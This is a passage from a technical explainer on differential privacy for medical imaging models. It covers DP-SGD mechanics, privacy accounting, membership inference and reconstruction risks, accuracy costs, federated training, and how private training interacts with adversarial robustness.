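| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 5 | No useful limit | 1.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 30% |
| 10 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people against a model trained at an HIV clinic, 100 of whom were in the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the attacker wrongly names 99 people as patients. Private training with ε = 1 limits the correct names to about three, so the list is nearly useless. With ε = 8, a more cautious attacker could in principle name 30 real patients and only one other person.

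### One step of private training

DP-SGD limits how far any one record can move the model's parameters, then adds random noise to hide that movement. The two-pixel model from the first section, with weights of 4 and −3 and a constant of −1, is small enough to work through the calculation by hand.

1. **Sample.** The algorithm includes each record in the batch independently, with a small fixed probability. Suppose it draws three patients.
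2. **Compute a gradient for each patient.** Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. **Clip.** The developer sets a maximum length C, here 0.5, and the algorithm shrinks any longer gradient to that length. A gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Patient | Pixels | True diagnosis | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.40) | Diseased | (−0.27, −0.18, −0.45) | 0.56 | (−0.24, −0.16, −0.41) |
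| B | (0.30, 0.50) | Healthy | (0.06, 0.11, 0.21) | 0.25 | (0.06, 0.11, 0.21) |
| C | (0.20, 0.70) | Diseased | (−0.18, −0.64, −0.91) | 1.12 | (−0.08, −0.28, −0.40) |

4. **Add noise.** The clipped gradients add up to (−0.26, −0.34, −0.60). The algorithm adds a random number to each entry, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 1, the draws might be 0.31, −0.42 and 0.18, which gives (0.05, −0.76, −0.42).
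5. **Average and update.** Dividing by the expected batch size of three gives (0.02, −0.25, −0.14). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 3.998 and −2.975 and the constant becomes −0.986.
6. **Account.** The software records how much privacy the step has spent.

The noise pushed the first weight in the wrong direction. In a batch of 128 similar patients, the sum would be about 43 times larger but the noise would be no larger, so the update would be far more accurate. However, taking a bigger batch from the same dataset weakens the privacy guarantee, because each record is used more often. Private training therefore tends to reduce accuracy most when the dataset is small.

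Clipping can also reduce what the model learns from unusual patients. Patient C has the disease, but the model gives this patient only a 9% probability of it, so it could learn the most from this record. Clipping removed more than half of the record's influence.

### Adding up the privacy spent

Every training step uses the data again, and under the simplest rule the steps' privacy budgets add up, so two steps with ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 0.2. That rule greatly overestimates the privacy loss over a long training run. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained on 153,502 chest X-rays for 150 passes with batches averaging 128. This comes to about 180,000 steps, so simple addition would multiply the ε of one step by 180,000.

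A privacy accountant calculates a tighter bound on the total privacy loss. The common version, based on Rényi differential privacy, tracks the distribution of the privacy loss instead of assuming the worst case at every step. The total then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, here by a factor of about 420. Developers usually fix the privacy budget, sampling probability and number of steps first, then use the accountant to calculate the noise multiplier that reaches the budget at the last step.

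Once private training ends, querying the model uses no more of the privacy budget, because the guarantee covers the parameters and therefore anything computed from them. Further training on the same patients' records does use more. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a scoping review by Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), explains the theory correctly but later advises hospitals to ration queries as if each one used up budget. That advice suits only systems that consult the original records or add noise to each answer.

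### Protecting an image or protecting a patient

In most medical experiments, a "record" is one image. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), which uses 110,525 X-rays from 67,205 patients, states that its guarantee applies to each image, not each patient. The chest X-ray collection in the 2024 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues held 193,311 images of 45,016 people, an average of more than four each.

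A per-image guarantee is weaker for a patient with four images. Removing one image can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so removing all four can multiply it by up to e^(4ε). With ε = 1 per image, the patient's ε is 4, and the limit on the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rises from 2.7% to about 55%. The allowance δ grows about 31-fold. These figures are upper bounds, and a direct analysis of the patient's risk might give lower ones.

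Several images of one person are also far from independent. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* describes a network that can match chest X-rays of the same person across datasets. An attacker who has one scan of a known patient could use such a network to find that patient's other scans.

To protect a patient, the algorithm has to sample all of their images together and clip the combined gradient. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) left this to future work in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. The private-training library they used samples images individually and clips each image's gradient, and one of their datasets has no patient identifiers.

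### Why measured attacks fall short of the limit

The definition assumes an attacker who already holds the target record, knows every other record, sees the noisy update at each step, and may have chosen the rest of the data to make the target stand out. A real attacker usually sees only the finished model's predictions. The limit also covers the most exposed record that could exist, while most tests average over ordinary ones. Measured attacks therefore often do far worse than the limit permits, but their results are weak evidence of what a better attack could do.

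Averages can also hide the patients at greatest risk. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured membership inference separately for each patient in seven datasets of images, heart traces and health records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then compared the models' confidence on a record when it was in the training data with their confidence when it was not. If the two sets of scores, on a logarithmic scale, have means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations s₁ and s₀, the attack's AUC for that record is

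Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With means of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the AUC is 0.92. A patient's score is the highest among their records, because identifying one record is enough.

Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing. For a small group of patients, it was almost always right. Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin photographs, the share with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest network, 1 in 1,000 for a large transformer, and 1 in 10 for the same type of transformer reading larger images. (This set has no patient identifiers, so Knolle and colleagues counted each photograph as a patient.)

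Patients from small groups were often the most exposed. Records of patients with Medicaid insurance were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable 1% of emergency department records as in the full dataset. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% as in the full dataset, even though the models were predicting breast density and never received the tumour findings. A model is more likely to memorise an unusual record because there are fewer similar records to learn from.

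Private training lowered the risk, and a smaller ε lowered it further. At ε = 1, however, some patients' scores still exceeded the limit that the per-image guarantee implies. Knolle and colleagues expected this because many patients had contributed several records. They recommend patient-level guarantees. Chance may explain part of the excess, since the highest of several estimates tends to be an overestimate.

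### What the 2026 review found

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. They write that the overwhelming majority used DP-SGD, but their tables list about 30 studies under DP-SGD and slightly more under other approaches.

Some of those approaches add noise to the data before training, which usually reduces accuracy more. Others train a generator privately and release artificial records. In a third approach, PATE, developers split the patients among several "teacher" models, add noise to the teachers' votes, and train a "student" model only on the noisy answers, not on patients' records. Studies that used PATE for synthetic data reported better results than with DP-SGD at small privacy budgets.

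The review concludes that imaging models can stay clinically acceptable at ε of about 10, but often lose substantial accuracy at about 1. The individual results vary widely:

| Task | No privacy | Strict budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90% (ε = 10) |
| Skin lesion photographs | 69% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61% (ε = 10) |
| Chest X-ray | 93% | 85% (ε = 1) | 91% (ε = 10) |
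| Tissue slides | 82% | 81% (ε = 2.9) | 78% (ε = 10) |

The figures are accuracies from different datasets and networks, so they cannot show which type of image loses the most accuracy. In the last row, accuracy is lower with the weaker privacy guarantee, which suggests that something besides the guarantee also differed between the runs. "Clinically acceptable" is the reviewers' judgement, because accuracy alone does not show how many patients a model would harm.

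Many studies tested only one privacy budget or left out δ, the clipping limit, the noise multiplier or the accountant. More than a third of the studies of methods other than DP-SGD omitted essential details such as ε and δ. Readers cannot check the privacy guarantee without these details. The review's own formula for DP-SGD contains an error. It adds the full noise σC to the average gradient instead of the sum, which for a batch of 128 is 128 times the standard amount.

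Only five of the studies examined fairness, mostly by age and sex, and the review found few that did so at more than one privacy budget. Several reported that private training widened the gaps between groups.

### How much accuracy it costs

*Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) compared privacy budgets on three different datasets. RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes. HAM10000 has about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, which the researchers divided by whether the lesion needed immediate treatment. The third has 131 CT scans, on which the model had to outline the liver and its tumours. All the networks started from random parameters.

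The first two rows give Matthews' correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones. The others give Dice scores.

| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε = 10⁹ or 10¹² | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Skin lesions | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Liver | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Liver tumours | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

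The model trained on the largest dataset kept 90% of its non-private score at ε = 1. The tumour model was useless at every ordinary privacy budget, but it wasn't good without private training either. A tumour fills a tiny part of each scan and is harder to outline than the liver, so dataset size is probably not the only reason for the difference.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) did much better at strict privacy budgets. They tested a chest X-ray classifier for eight findings on 39,809 images, and a pancreatic cancer classifier on one CT scan from each of 1,625 patients.

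| ε | AUC, chest X-rays | AUC, pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| 1.06 | 0.850 | 0.956 |
| About 8 | 0.874 | 0.993 |
| No privacy | 0.897 | 0.997 |

At ε = 8, the loss on the cancer scans was not statistically significant, though a test set of 325 patients could easily be too small to detect a slight one. The X-ray network started from parameters trained on 210,652 other chest X-rays, an advantage that Ziller and colleagues' networks lacked. The guarantee did not cover the patients those other images came from, which is why Ziller and colleagues had rejected pre-training on medical images.

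In a 2026 study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how much a network's starting parameters affect its performance. They trained one type of network from five sets of starting parameters on five chest X-ray datasets totalling 591,884 images. The table gives the AUC averaged over five labels and all five datasets.

| Starting parameters | No privacy | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.639 | 0.521 |
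| Trained on ImageNet photographs, with labels | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Trained on web images, without labels | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Trained on chest X-rays, without privacy | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| Trained on chest X-rays, with privacy (ε = 7.93) | 0.844 | 0.772 |

Chest X-ray pre-training beat ImageNet pre-training by less than 0.03 without privacy and by 0.15 at the strict privacy budget. A network already trained on X-rays needs only small corrections, so it can learn from fewer and noisier updates. Doing the pre-training privately addresses the objection about the earlier patients, because it protects their images too. At ε ≤ 1, private pre-training still beat both starting points trained on ordinary pictures.

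The comparison favours the network pretrained on chest X-rays, because it had already learned the same five labels and the researchers gave it half the learning rate of the others in private training. The randomly initialised network is a weak comparison, because on one dataset it performed no better than chance even without private training.

Training fewer parameters also helps. The algorithm adds noise to the update of every parameter it trains, and this network has 49.5 million parameters. With σ = 1, the noise in one step has a length of about 7,000 times C, while 128 clipped gradients can add up to at most 128 times C. Training doesn't fail completely because most of that noise is in directions that hardly affect the diagnosis. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids much of the noise by freezing the network and training small additional matrices. With the chest X-ray starting point and ε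 ≤ 1, LoRA raised the AUC from 0.905 to 0.925 on one dataset and from 0.780 to 0.810 on another. Without privacy, the AUCs were 0.943 and 0.835, so LoRA recovered about half of the AUC lost to private training.

Average AUC can understate how much accuracy a clinic would lose with private training. With full training from the chest X-ray starting point, the strict privacy budget lowered average sensitivity from 81.0% to 77.9% and specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%. The private model would therefore miss 31 more of every 1,000 patients who have a finding and raise 60 more false alarms for every 1,000 who do not.

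### Which patients lose most

Evidence from large X-ray sets is mixed on whether private training harms small groups most. Such harm might be expected because clipping limits what a model can learn from unusual records. In the 2024 study, the drop in AUC for each finding had almost no correlation with its number of examples (0.06), but drops tended to be larger for findings that were already hard to recognise. At ε = 7.89, AUC fell by 0.038 for congestion and by 0.016 for fluid around the right lung.

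Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured fairness in that study by comparing each group's share of correct answers with everyone else's. Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, yet they had an advantage of 4 points without private training and 7 points at ε = 0.29. The researchers suggest that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because the patients hold still and have fewer other illnesses. For patients aged 80 and over, the disadvantage shrank from 2.7 to 1.6 points.

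They concluded that private training largely did not increase discrimination. However, at the strictest privacy budget, their AUC figures fell more for the oldest patients (by 0.069) than for those under 30 (by 0.052). AUC can show a different pattern from the share of correct answers because only the latter depends on the threshold for calling a finding present.

The newer study also found that, among the pre-trained networks at ε ≤ 1, patients aged 70 and over had the lowest AUC of the three age bands. With chest X-ray pre-training, private training widened the gap between the best and worst age bands only from 0.039 to 0.044 and lowered the worst group's AUC by 0.059. With ImageNet pre-training, it narrowed the gap slightly but lowered the worst group's AUC by 0.177. A hospital that checked only how privacy changed the gap would have preferred the ImageNet model, even though it performed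 much worse for the worst group.

Knolle and colleagues' results indicate that the patients whose records are most exposed without private training are often from small groups. Clipping may also prevent the model from learning from these patients' records. Because they can be disadvantaged with or without private training, a developer needs to report both privacy risk and accuracy for each group.

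### Private training across several hospitals

In federated learning, each hospital can run DP-SGD on its own patients before sending an update, which protects patients even if the central server is dishonest. Alternatively, the server can add noise after combining the updates, but this protects patients only if the server is honest.

Without either protection, an update can reveal a great deal about the training data. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues, 2026) simulated six hospitals training a small language model on clinical text. The server secretly added a layer to the model, then recovered the text by dividing one gradient by another, as in the two-pixel example in the first section. It exactly reconstructed between 27% and 75% of the 32-token sequences (tokens are words or parts of words). Batch size had the largest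 effect on recovery, which fell on discharge summaries from 65–70% with 64 sequences per batch to 27–29% with 256.

This is a worst case because the server had to alter the model and see each hospital's update separately, with no added noise or encryption to hide it. The extra layer enlarged the model by about 1.4%, which a hospital could detect by counting parameters. The researchers did not test whether differential privacy would have stopped the attack.

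Results with private federated training remain limited. The method in *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds more noise for images that a simulated attack can reconstruct more easily. On a COVID-19 dataset at ε = 1, it reached 59% accuracy, compared with 42% and 45% for two earlier methods, and reconstructed images bore almost no resemblance to the originals. However, the guarantee differs from image to image, so this ε is not directly comparable with the others in this section, and 59% would be poor for a diagnostic model. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) reports gains of 0.028 to 0.041 in AUC over simpler federated methods when hospitals keep adding new cases and labels, but its four "hospitals" are subsets of one hospital's data.

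Federated learning does not protect the finished model against membership inference, as Knolle and colleagues point out. An attacker can query the model in the same way no matter where it was trained.

### Is a very large ε defensible?

Ziller and colleagues argue that even very weak differential privacy is worth using, and they call it negligent to train on sensitive data without any. In their view, patients care most about someone reconstructing their scans, and membership inference is a minor threat because the attacker must already have the record. They tested reconstruction with a malicious server that could redesign the network and reduce each batch to a single image. Without differential privacy, the attack recovered essentially every image. With differential privacy at ε = 10⁹ on the two smaller datasets and 10¹² on RadImageNet, it recovered none well enough to count as a success,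 and the models were almost as accurate as non-private ones. At ε = 10¹⁵, however, it closely reconstructed 39% of the liver images.

The noise provides real protection even at ε = 10⁹, where the formal guarantee allows any attack to succeed. Noise that is small compared with the length of the whole gradient can still be much larger than each entry. If a gradient of length C is spread over a million parameters, a typical entry is about 0.001C, so noise of 0.02C is 20 times larger. This defeats the attack that the researchers tried, but a better one might average the noise away or exploit prior knowledge of how scans look. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits, and warn against treating their results as permission to use any budget. For the liver scans, those limits allow a worst-case attacker to reconstruct up to 18% of the data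 at ε = 8 and 74% at ε = 20.

The baseline also exaggerates how much private training protects patients in ordinary use. When the server kept the normal batch of 3,328 RadImageNet images, it could reconstruct fewer than 5% of them even without added noise.

The case against large budgets has grown stronger since 2023. Ziller and colleagues note that some researchers already considered ε between 8 and 32 meaningless. Knolle and colleagues, who include two researchers from Ziller's group, then showed that membership inference can be nearly certain for individual patients. Some patients remained vulnerable even when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, or a single channel of a 12-channel heart trace. An employer or relative might have this much information.

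Both sides have a point, because they are concerned with different harms. For a model trained on a general hospital population, knowing that someone was in the training set reveals little about them, and a large ε is a precaution against reconstruction that sacrifices little accuracy. A developer who uses one should describe it as added noise that resisted certain attacks, not as a mathematical guarantee. For a model trained on people with one stigmatised or serious disease, membership reveals the diagnosis, and only a small ε that covers all of a patient's data limits that harm. The newer X-ray results make a small ε easier to demand, since LoRA and a suitable starting point reduced the AUC lost at ε ≤ 1 per image to about 0.02 on the two datasets tested. Nobody has shown the same for small sets of three-dimensional scans, where a strict budget could leave a hospital with a model that misses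 most tumours. In that case, keeping the model inside the hospital and restricting who can query it may protect patients better than training it with a budget too large to give a useful guarantee.

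## Does private training help against altered inputs?

Private training does not reliably protect a model from evasion attacks. In experiments, its effect on robust accuracy has ranged from a large loss to a substantial gain, depending mainly on the clipping limit, the learning rate and which layers the developer trained. None of those experiments used diagnostic images.

### What the guarantee leaves out

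Private training may help against altered inputs. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient and adds noise, so the model cannot bend its decision boundary sharply around one unusual patient. A smoother boundary should leave fewer places where a small change flips the diagnosis. But Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, point out that private training could strengthen or weaken this protection. It may even out the size of the area around each example in which the diagnosis stays the same, enlarging some areas and shrinking others.

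The formal guarantee compares models trained with and without one patient's record, so it does not show whether private training helps against an evasion attack, which changes a new patient's image and leaves the training set alone. If a developer had picked the two-pixel model's weights by hand, without using any patient's record, the model's ε would be 0, the strongest guarantee possible. Changing each pixel by 0.05 would still turn "disease" into "healthy". PixelDP does limit the effect of altered pixels, but only because it treats the image itself as the database.

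### Experiments in which private models did worse

Tursynbek and colleagues trained the same small network with and without differential privacy on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The private version had an ε below 5. They then attacked both with 40 steps of PGD.

| Attack budget (pixel scale 0 to 1) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, private training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 96.5% |
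| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The private model was also less accurate on images with everyday faults, averaging 74.7% across 31 kinds of fault, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary model. A change in brightness cut the private model's accuracy to 27.6%, while the ordinary model still scored 96.7%. Scanners differ in brightness and contrast, so this weakness could affect a hospital even without an attacker.

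In one result that seemed to point the other way, accuracy with a high clipping limit stopped falling as the FGSM attack grew stronger. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, investigated this with two network designs, four noise levels and four clipping limits. Against one design, PGD also stopped reducing accuracy further when the noise and clipping limit were high. They then tried the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from an image the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the answer wrong.

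The table shows the share of images on which this attack succeeded with a change of L2 norm 1. "Custom" is the design where PGD had stalled.

| Noise multiplier | Clipping limit | LeNet | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 65.2% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 91.5% | 93.6% |

The models that had looked robust against PGD were among the easiest to fool. PGD had stalled on them because many of their gradients were zero and others were extremely large, a fault known as gradient masking.

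The second and third rows have the same ε, and so the same privacy guarantee for patients, because the noise grows in proportion to the clipping limit. But raising the limit from 1 to 10 quadrupled the attack's success against the custom network.

### Experiments in which private models did as well or better

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared settings that earlier researchers had chosen for accuracy with settings they found by searching for robustness. The table shows results under PGD with a budget of 4/255, and the private models have an ε of 2.

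| Training | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Private, settings chosen for accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% |
| Private, settings chosen for robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% |
| Private, with adversarial training | 90.5% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary, settings chosen for accuracy | 94.6% | 16.0% |
| Ordinary, settings chosen for robustness | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 93.4% | 83.1% |

The learning rate alone could produce most of this difference. In a test that scaled every gradient to the same length, raising the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 increased accuracy on unaltered photographs from 89.5% to 92.7%, but reduced accuracy under a weaker attack of 2/255 from 81.0% to 27.0%. A developer who tuned only for accuracy on unaltered photographs would have picked the most vulnerable private model in the test.

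Bu and Zhang's theory explains how clipping could help. Suppose a model gives each patient one score. Healthy patients' scores cluster around −1 (standard deviation 0.2), and diseased patients' scores are spread around +1 (standard deviation 0.8). If the groups are equally common, the most accurate cut-off is about −0.5, with an error rate of 1.8%. But this cut-off is close to the healthy scores, so an attacker who can shift every score by 0.3 towards the other group raises the error rate to 11.3%.

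Ordinary training moves the cut-off towards −0.5 because the badly misjudged diseased patients have the largest gradients. Strong clipping gives every patient equal influence, which can leave the cut-off nearer the middle. With the cut-off at 0, the error rate is only 9.6% under attack but 5.3% without one, and almost all the errors without an attack are missed disease. A hospital might reasonably decide that the lower error rate under attack does not justify the missed disease.

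Bu and Zhang used only gradient-based attacks in these experiments, so they did not repeat the check that had revealed gradient masking in the earlier models. Masking is still unlikely to explain the robust private model's results, because its accuracy fell to 1.2% as the attack budget rose to 16/255.

### Which settings explain the disagreement

In DP-SGD, the learning rate multiplied by the clipping limit sets both the largest step one example can cause and the size of the noise. Boenisch and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 10 without changing the learning rate, so both became ten times larger. Bu and Zhang recommend a small limit and a learning rate tuned to match. Both results suggest that private models become fragile when the training steps and their noise are too large.

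Tursynbek and colleagues found that a smaller clipping limit reduced robustness, but they held the noise constant, so lowering the limit made the noise larger relative to the gradients.

The privacy budget had less effect on accuracy under the 4/255 attack when the other settings were chosen for robustness. Accuracy was then 68.9% at ε = 2 and 71.1% at ε = 8, compared with 0.2% and 28.1% when the settings were chosen for accuracy.

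The choice of which layers to train also matters. Most of the evidence that private training can improve robustness comes from training a single layer on top of frozen features. When Bu and Zhang instead trained every layer of a network on more than 200,000 photographs of faces, an attack of 2/255 cut accuracy to about 1% with or without privacy. Under an attack measured by L2 distance, accuracy was 47% to 57% for the private versions and 67% for the ordinary one. Bu and Zhang did not search for robust settings in this test, so better ones may exist.

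In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) suggest why training more of the network might hurt. The noise added in private training leaves random patterns in the weights that are unrelated to the diagnosis, and an attacker can exploit them. Xu and Chen prove an upper limit on the loss under attack that rises with the noise. The loss itself also rose for some groups in their simulated data, although the proof doesn't show that it must.

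Their test on digits raises a concern about small lesions. They added borders to the images and shrank them back to the original size, so that each digit filled less of the picture. Private models read 95% of attacked digits correctly without borders, but only 1% with the widest borders. At that width, they still read 86% of digits that had not been attacked. The paper gives no matching figures for ordinary training, so the fall may have little to do with privacy.

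Medical researchers have rarely tested whether private training helps against altered inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues list 19 evaluations of attacks on private medical models, all of them privacy attacks. A developer should therefore measure robust accuracy after private training instead of assuming that it has risen or fallen. Tuning the settings on patients' records uses more of the privacy budget, so it is safer to tune them on public images.

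### A 2026 study of hospital and census records

The closest medical evidence comes from tables of patient data. In *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*, Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026) predicted income using 48,842 census records, and death in hospital using about 430,000 admissions from the MIMIC-IV database. They wrote each record as text, such as "age: 35 occupation: Sales", and trained two language models at nine privacy budgets and without private training.

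These models use attention, weights that set how much each word contributes to the output. The researchers sorted the features into relevant ones, such as diagnostic codes and laboratory results, and irrelevant ones, such as ethnicity and insurance type. As ε fell, attention moved from the relevant features to the irrelevant ones. On the census data, the size of this shift had a rank correlation of 0.93 with attack success.

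Sardar and colleagues conclude that the shift in attention makes private models vulnerable, but the correlation is weak evidence of a cause because any two quantities that change steadily with ε will be correlated. Their formula also counts an attack as successful whenever the model misclassifies the altered record, even if it also misclassified the original. Ordinary errors rise as ε falls, so the measured success rate would rise even if the attack had no effect.

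The same problem affects their finding that, at ε = 10, attacks succeeded on 47% of patients who died but 19% of those who survived. Some of that difference probably comes from deaths the model would have missed without an attack. They also report that patients who died made up 68% of successful attacks, although these rates imply about 24%.

Their own attack replaces supposedly irrelevant values with others that would be plausible for the same person. They combined two methods to detect it. An Isolation Forest splits the model's internal representations at random and flags records that a few splits can separate from the rest. An attention check flags records with an unusual balance between relevant and irrelevant features. The table gives each detector's AUC on the census data at ε = 10.

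| Detector | PGD | Plausible substitutions | Substitutions designed to evade the attention check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Attention check | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Both combined (TrustScore) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The Isolation Forest detected PGD well but did little better than chance against altered records that still looked real. This weakness probably applies to images too, since any detector of unusual inputs will struggle with a change that looks normal. Similarly, in the thyroid ultrasound experiment, no cleaning filter significantly helped against a perturbation that resembled tissue texture.

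The rest is harder to apply to images. A pixel has no fixed meaning, so researchers can't list irrelevant pixels in advance, as they can with record fields such as insurance type. They could measure how much attention a vision transformer gives to a lesion and to the background, but they would need images with the lesions marked. Many diagnostic networks, including those in most of the experiments above, have no attention weights to measure. The attack also differs because it swaps whole values instead of making many tiny changes to pixels. The results apply more directly to hospital risk scores calculated from patient records than to X-ray models.

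### Adversarial training can expose patients

Defending against altered inputs can also weaken privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference against models trained with six such defences, including PGD-based adversarial training. All six defences made the models leak more about which examples they were trained on. The paper measured this leak by the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. The advantage rose by a factor of up to 4.5 on a set of faces, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on pictures of clothing. If an attacker guessed correctly 55% of the time against an ordinary model, a 4.5-fold increase in advantage would raise that to 72.5%.

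The likely cause is that adversarial training keeps the model's predictions stable around each training image, which ties the model more closely to those images. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 99% on its training photographs and 87% on new ones, while an ordinary network scored 100% and 95%. The wider gap makes it easier to tell which images were in the training set. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) also attributes the leak to overfitting. However, Tursynbek and colleagues report that Hayes proved adversarial training can raise or lower the risk, depending on the attack budget and the size of the training set.

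Later work found a similar conflict for model inversion, in which an attacker tries to rebuild training images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested three defences against it, none of which was differential privacy. The defences that leaked less also had lower robust accuracy. The paper attributes this to non-robust features, patterns that help a model predict the label but can be reversed by a small change. Images rebuilt from such patterns presumably look less like the originals. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same relationship across a wider range of defences when the attacks were adapted to each defence.

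Differential privacy can limit how much adversarial training leaks about patients in the training data. The algorithm creates each attacked image from one patient's record and the current model, so it can clip that patient's gradient and add noise as usual, and the privacy guarantee still holds. In Bu and Zhang's tests, adding differential privacy lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack by 7.5 points, but they did not run membership inference to measure the privacy benefit.

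### Combining private training with cleaning and deferral

No published experiment appears to have tested private training, input cleaning and deferral together on attacked medical images, but some separate results indicate how they would interact.

A fixed filter uses no privacy budget, because it does not depend on patients' records. A denoiser trained on those records needs its own private training, and its ε adds to the total. Filtering may not reduce a private model's accuracy much more than an ordinary model's. In the tests on digits, the private model was 2.6 points less accurate than the ordinary one after JPEG compression, the same gap as on unaltered images, and 4.7 points less accurate after a Gaussian blur. Those images had not been attacked, so the figures do not show whether filtering protects against attacks.

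Randomised smoothing may be harder to combine with private training. According to Xu and Chen, Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that DP-SGD makes the loss less smooth and that restoring certified robustness required specialised smoothing methods.

Deferral depends on the model's confidence, which private training can distort. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found poor calibration across image and language tasks and identified clipping as a major cause. Two simple corrections, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.1 on average over seven tasks, with little loss of accuracy. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. With a temperature of 2, a probability of 0.93 becomes 0.78. The researchers fitted the corrections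 privately to avoid exposing the patients whose data they used.

This correction makes a stated probability more trustworthy but does not help detect an attack. With two possible diagnoses, dividing every score by the same number does not change how the cases rank by confidence. A hospital that defers its least certain 10% of cases would therefore defer the same patients with or without the correction.

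The method of estimating uncertainty also affects the privacy budget. Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network repeatedly, which uses no more of the budget. An ensemble of five networks, each trained on all the patients with ε = 1, has a total ε of up to 5 by simple addition. Giving each network a different fifth of the patients keeps the total at 1, but each network then learns from much less data, and private training already reduces accuracy most on small datasets. With conformal prediction, the model's privacy guarantee does not cover the calibration patients unless the developer also calculates the threshold privately.

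## What do TensorFlow Privacy and CleverHans do?

TensorFlow Privacy trains models with differential privacy and calculates the resulting ε. CleverHans generates adversarial examples, so that a developer can measure how easily an evasion attack fools a model. Installing CleverHans does not protect a model, although *Robustness in deep learning models for medical diagnostics* (Javed, El-Sappagh and Abuhmed, 2024) lists both among tools developed to "enhance the robustness of medical systems".

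### What each library computes

TensorFlow Privacy supplies private versions of the usual optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. For example, a developer who trains with Adam replaces it with DPKerasAdamOptimizer. Following TensorFlow's guide, the developer also computes a separate loss for each image instead of a single average, because the optimiser needs separate gradients to clip.

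An accounting function then calculates ε from the number of images, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, the noise multiplier and δ. The developer enters these values, and the function does not check them against the training run, so ε is correct only if they match that run.

The project also offers membership inference tests, which score how well an attacker could tell training images from others. *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow* (Song and Marn, 2020) presents them as a way to assess classification models. They work on any classifier, whether or not it was trained with privacy protection. Since version 0.9.0 they have been in a separate package, tensorflow-empirical-privacy, according to TensorFlow's *Releases*.

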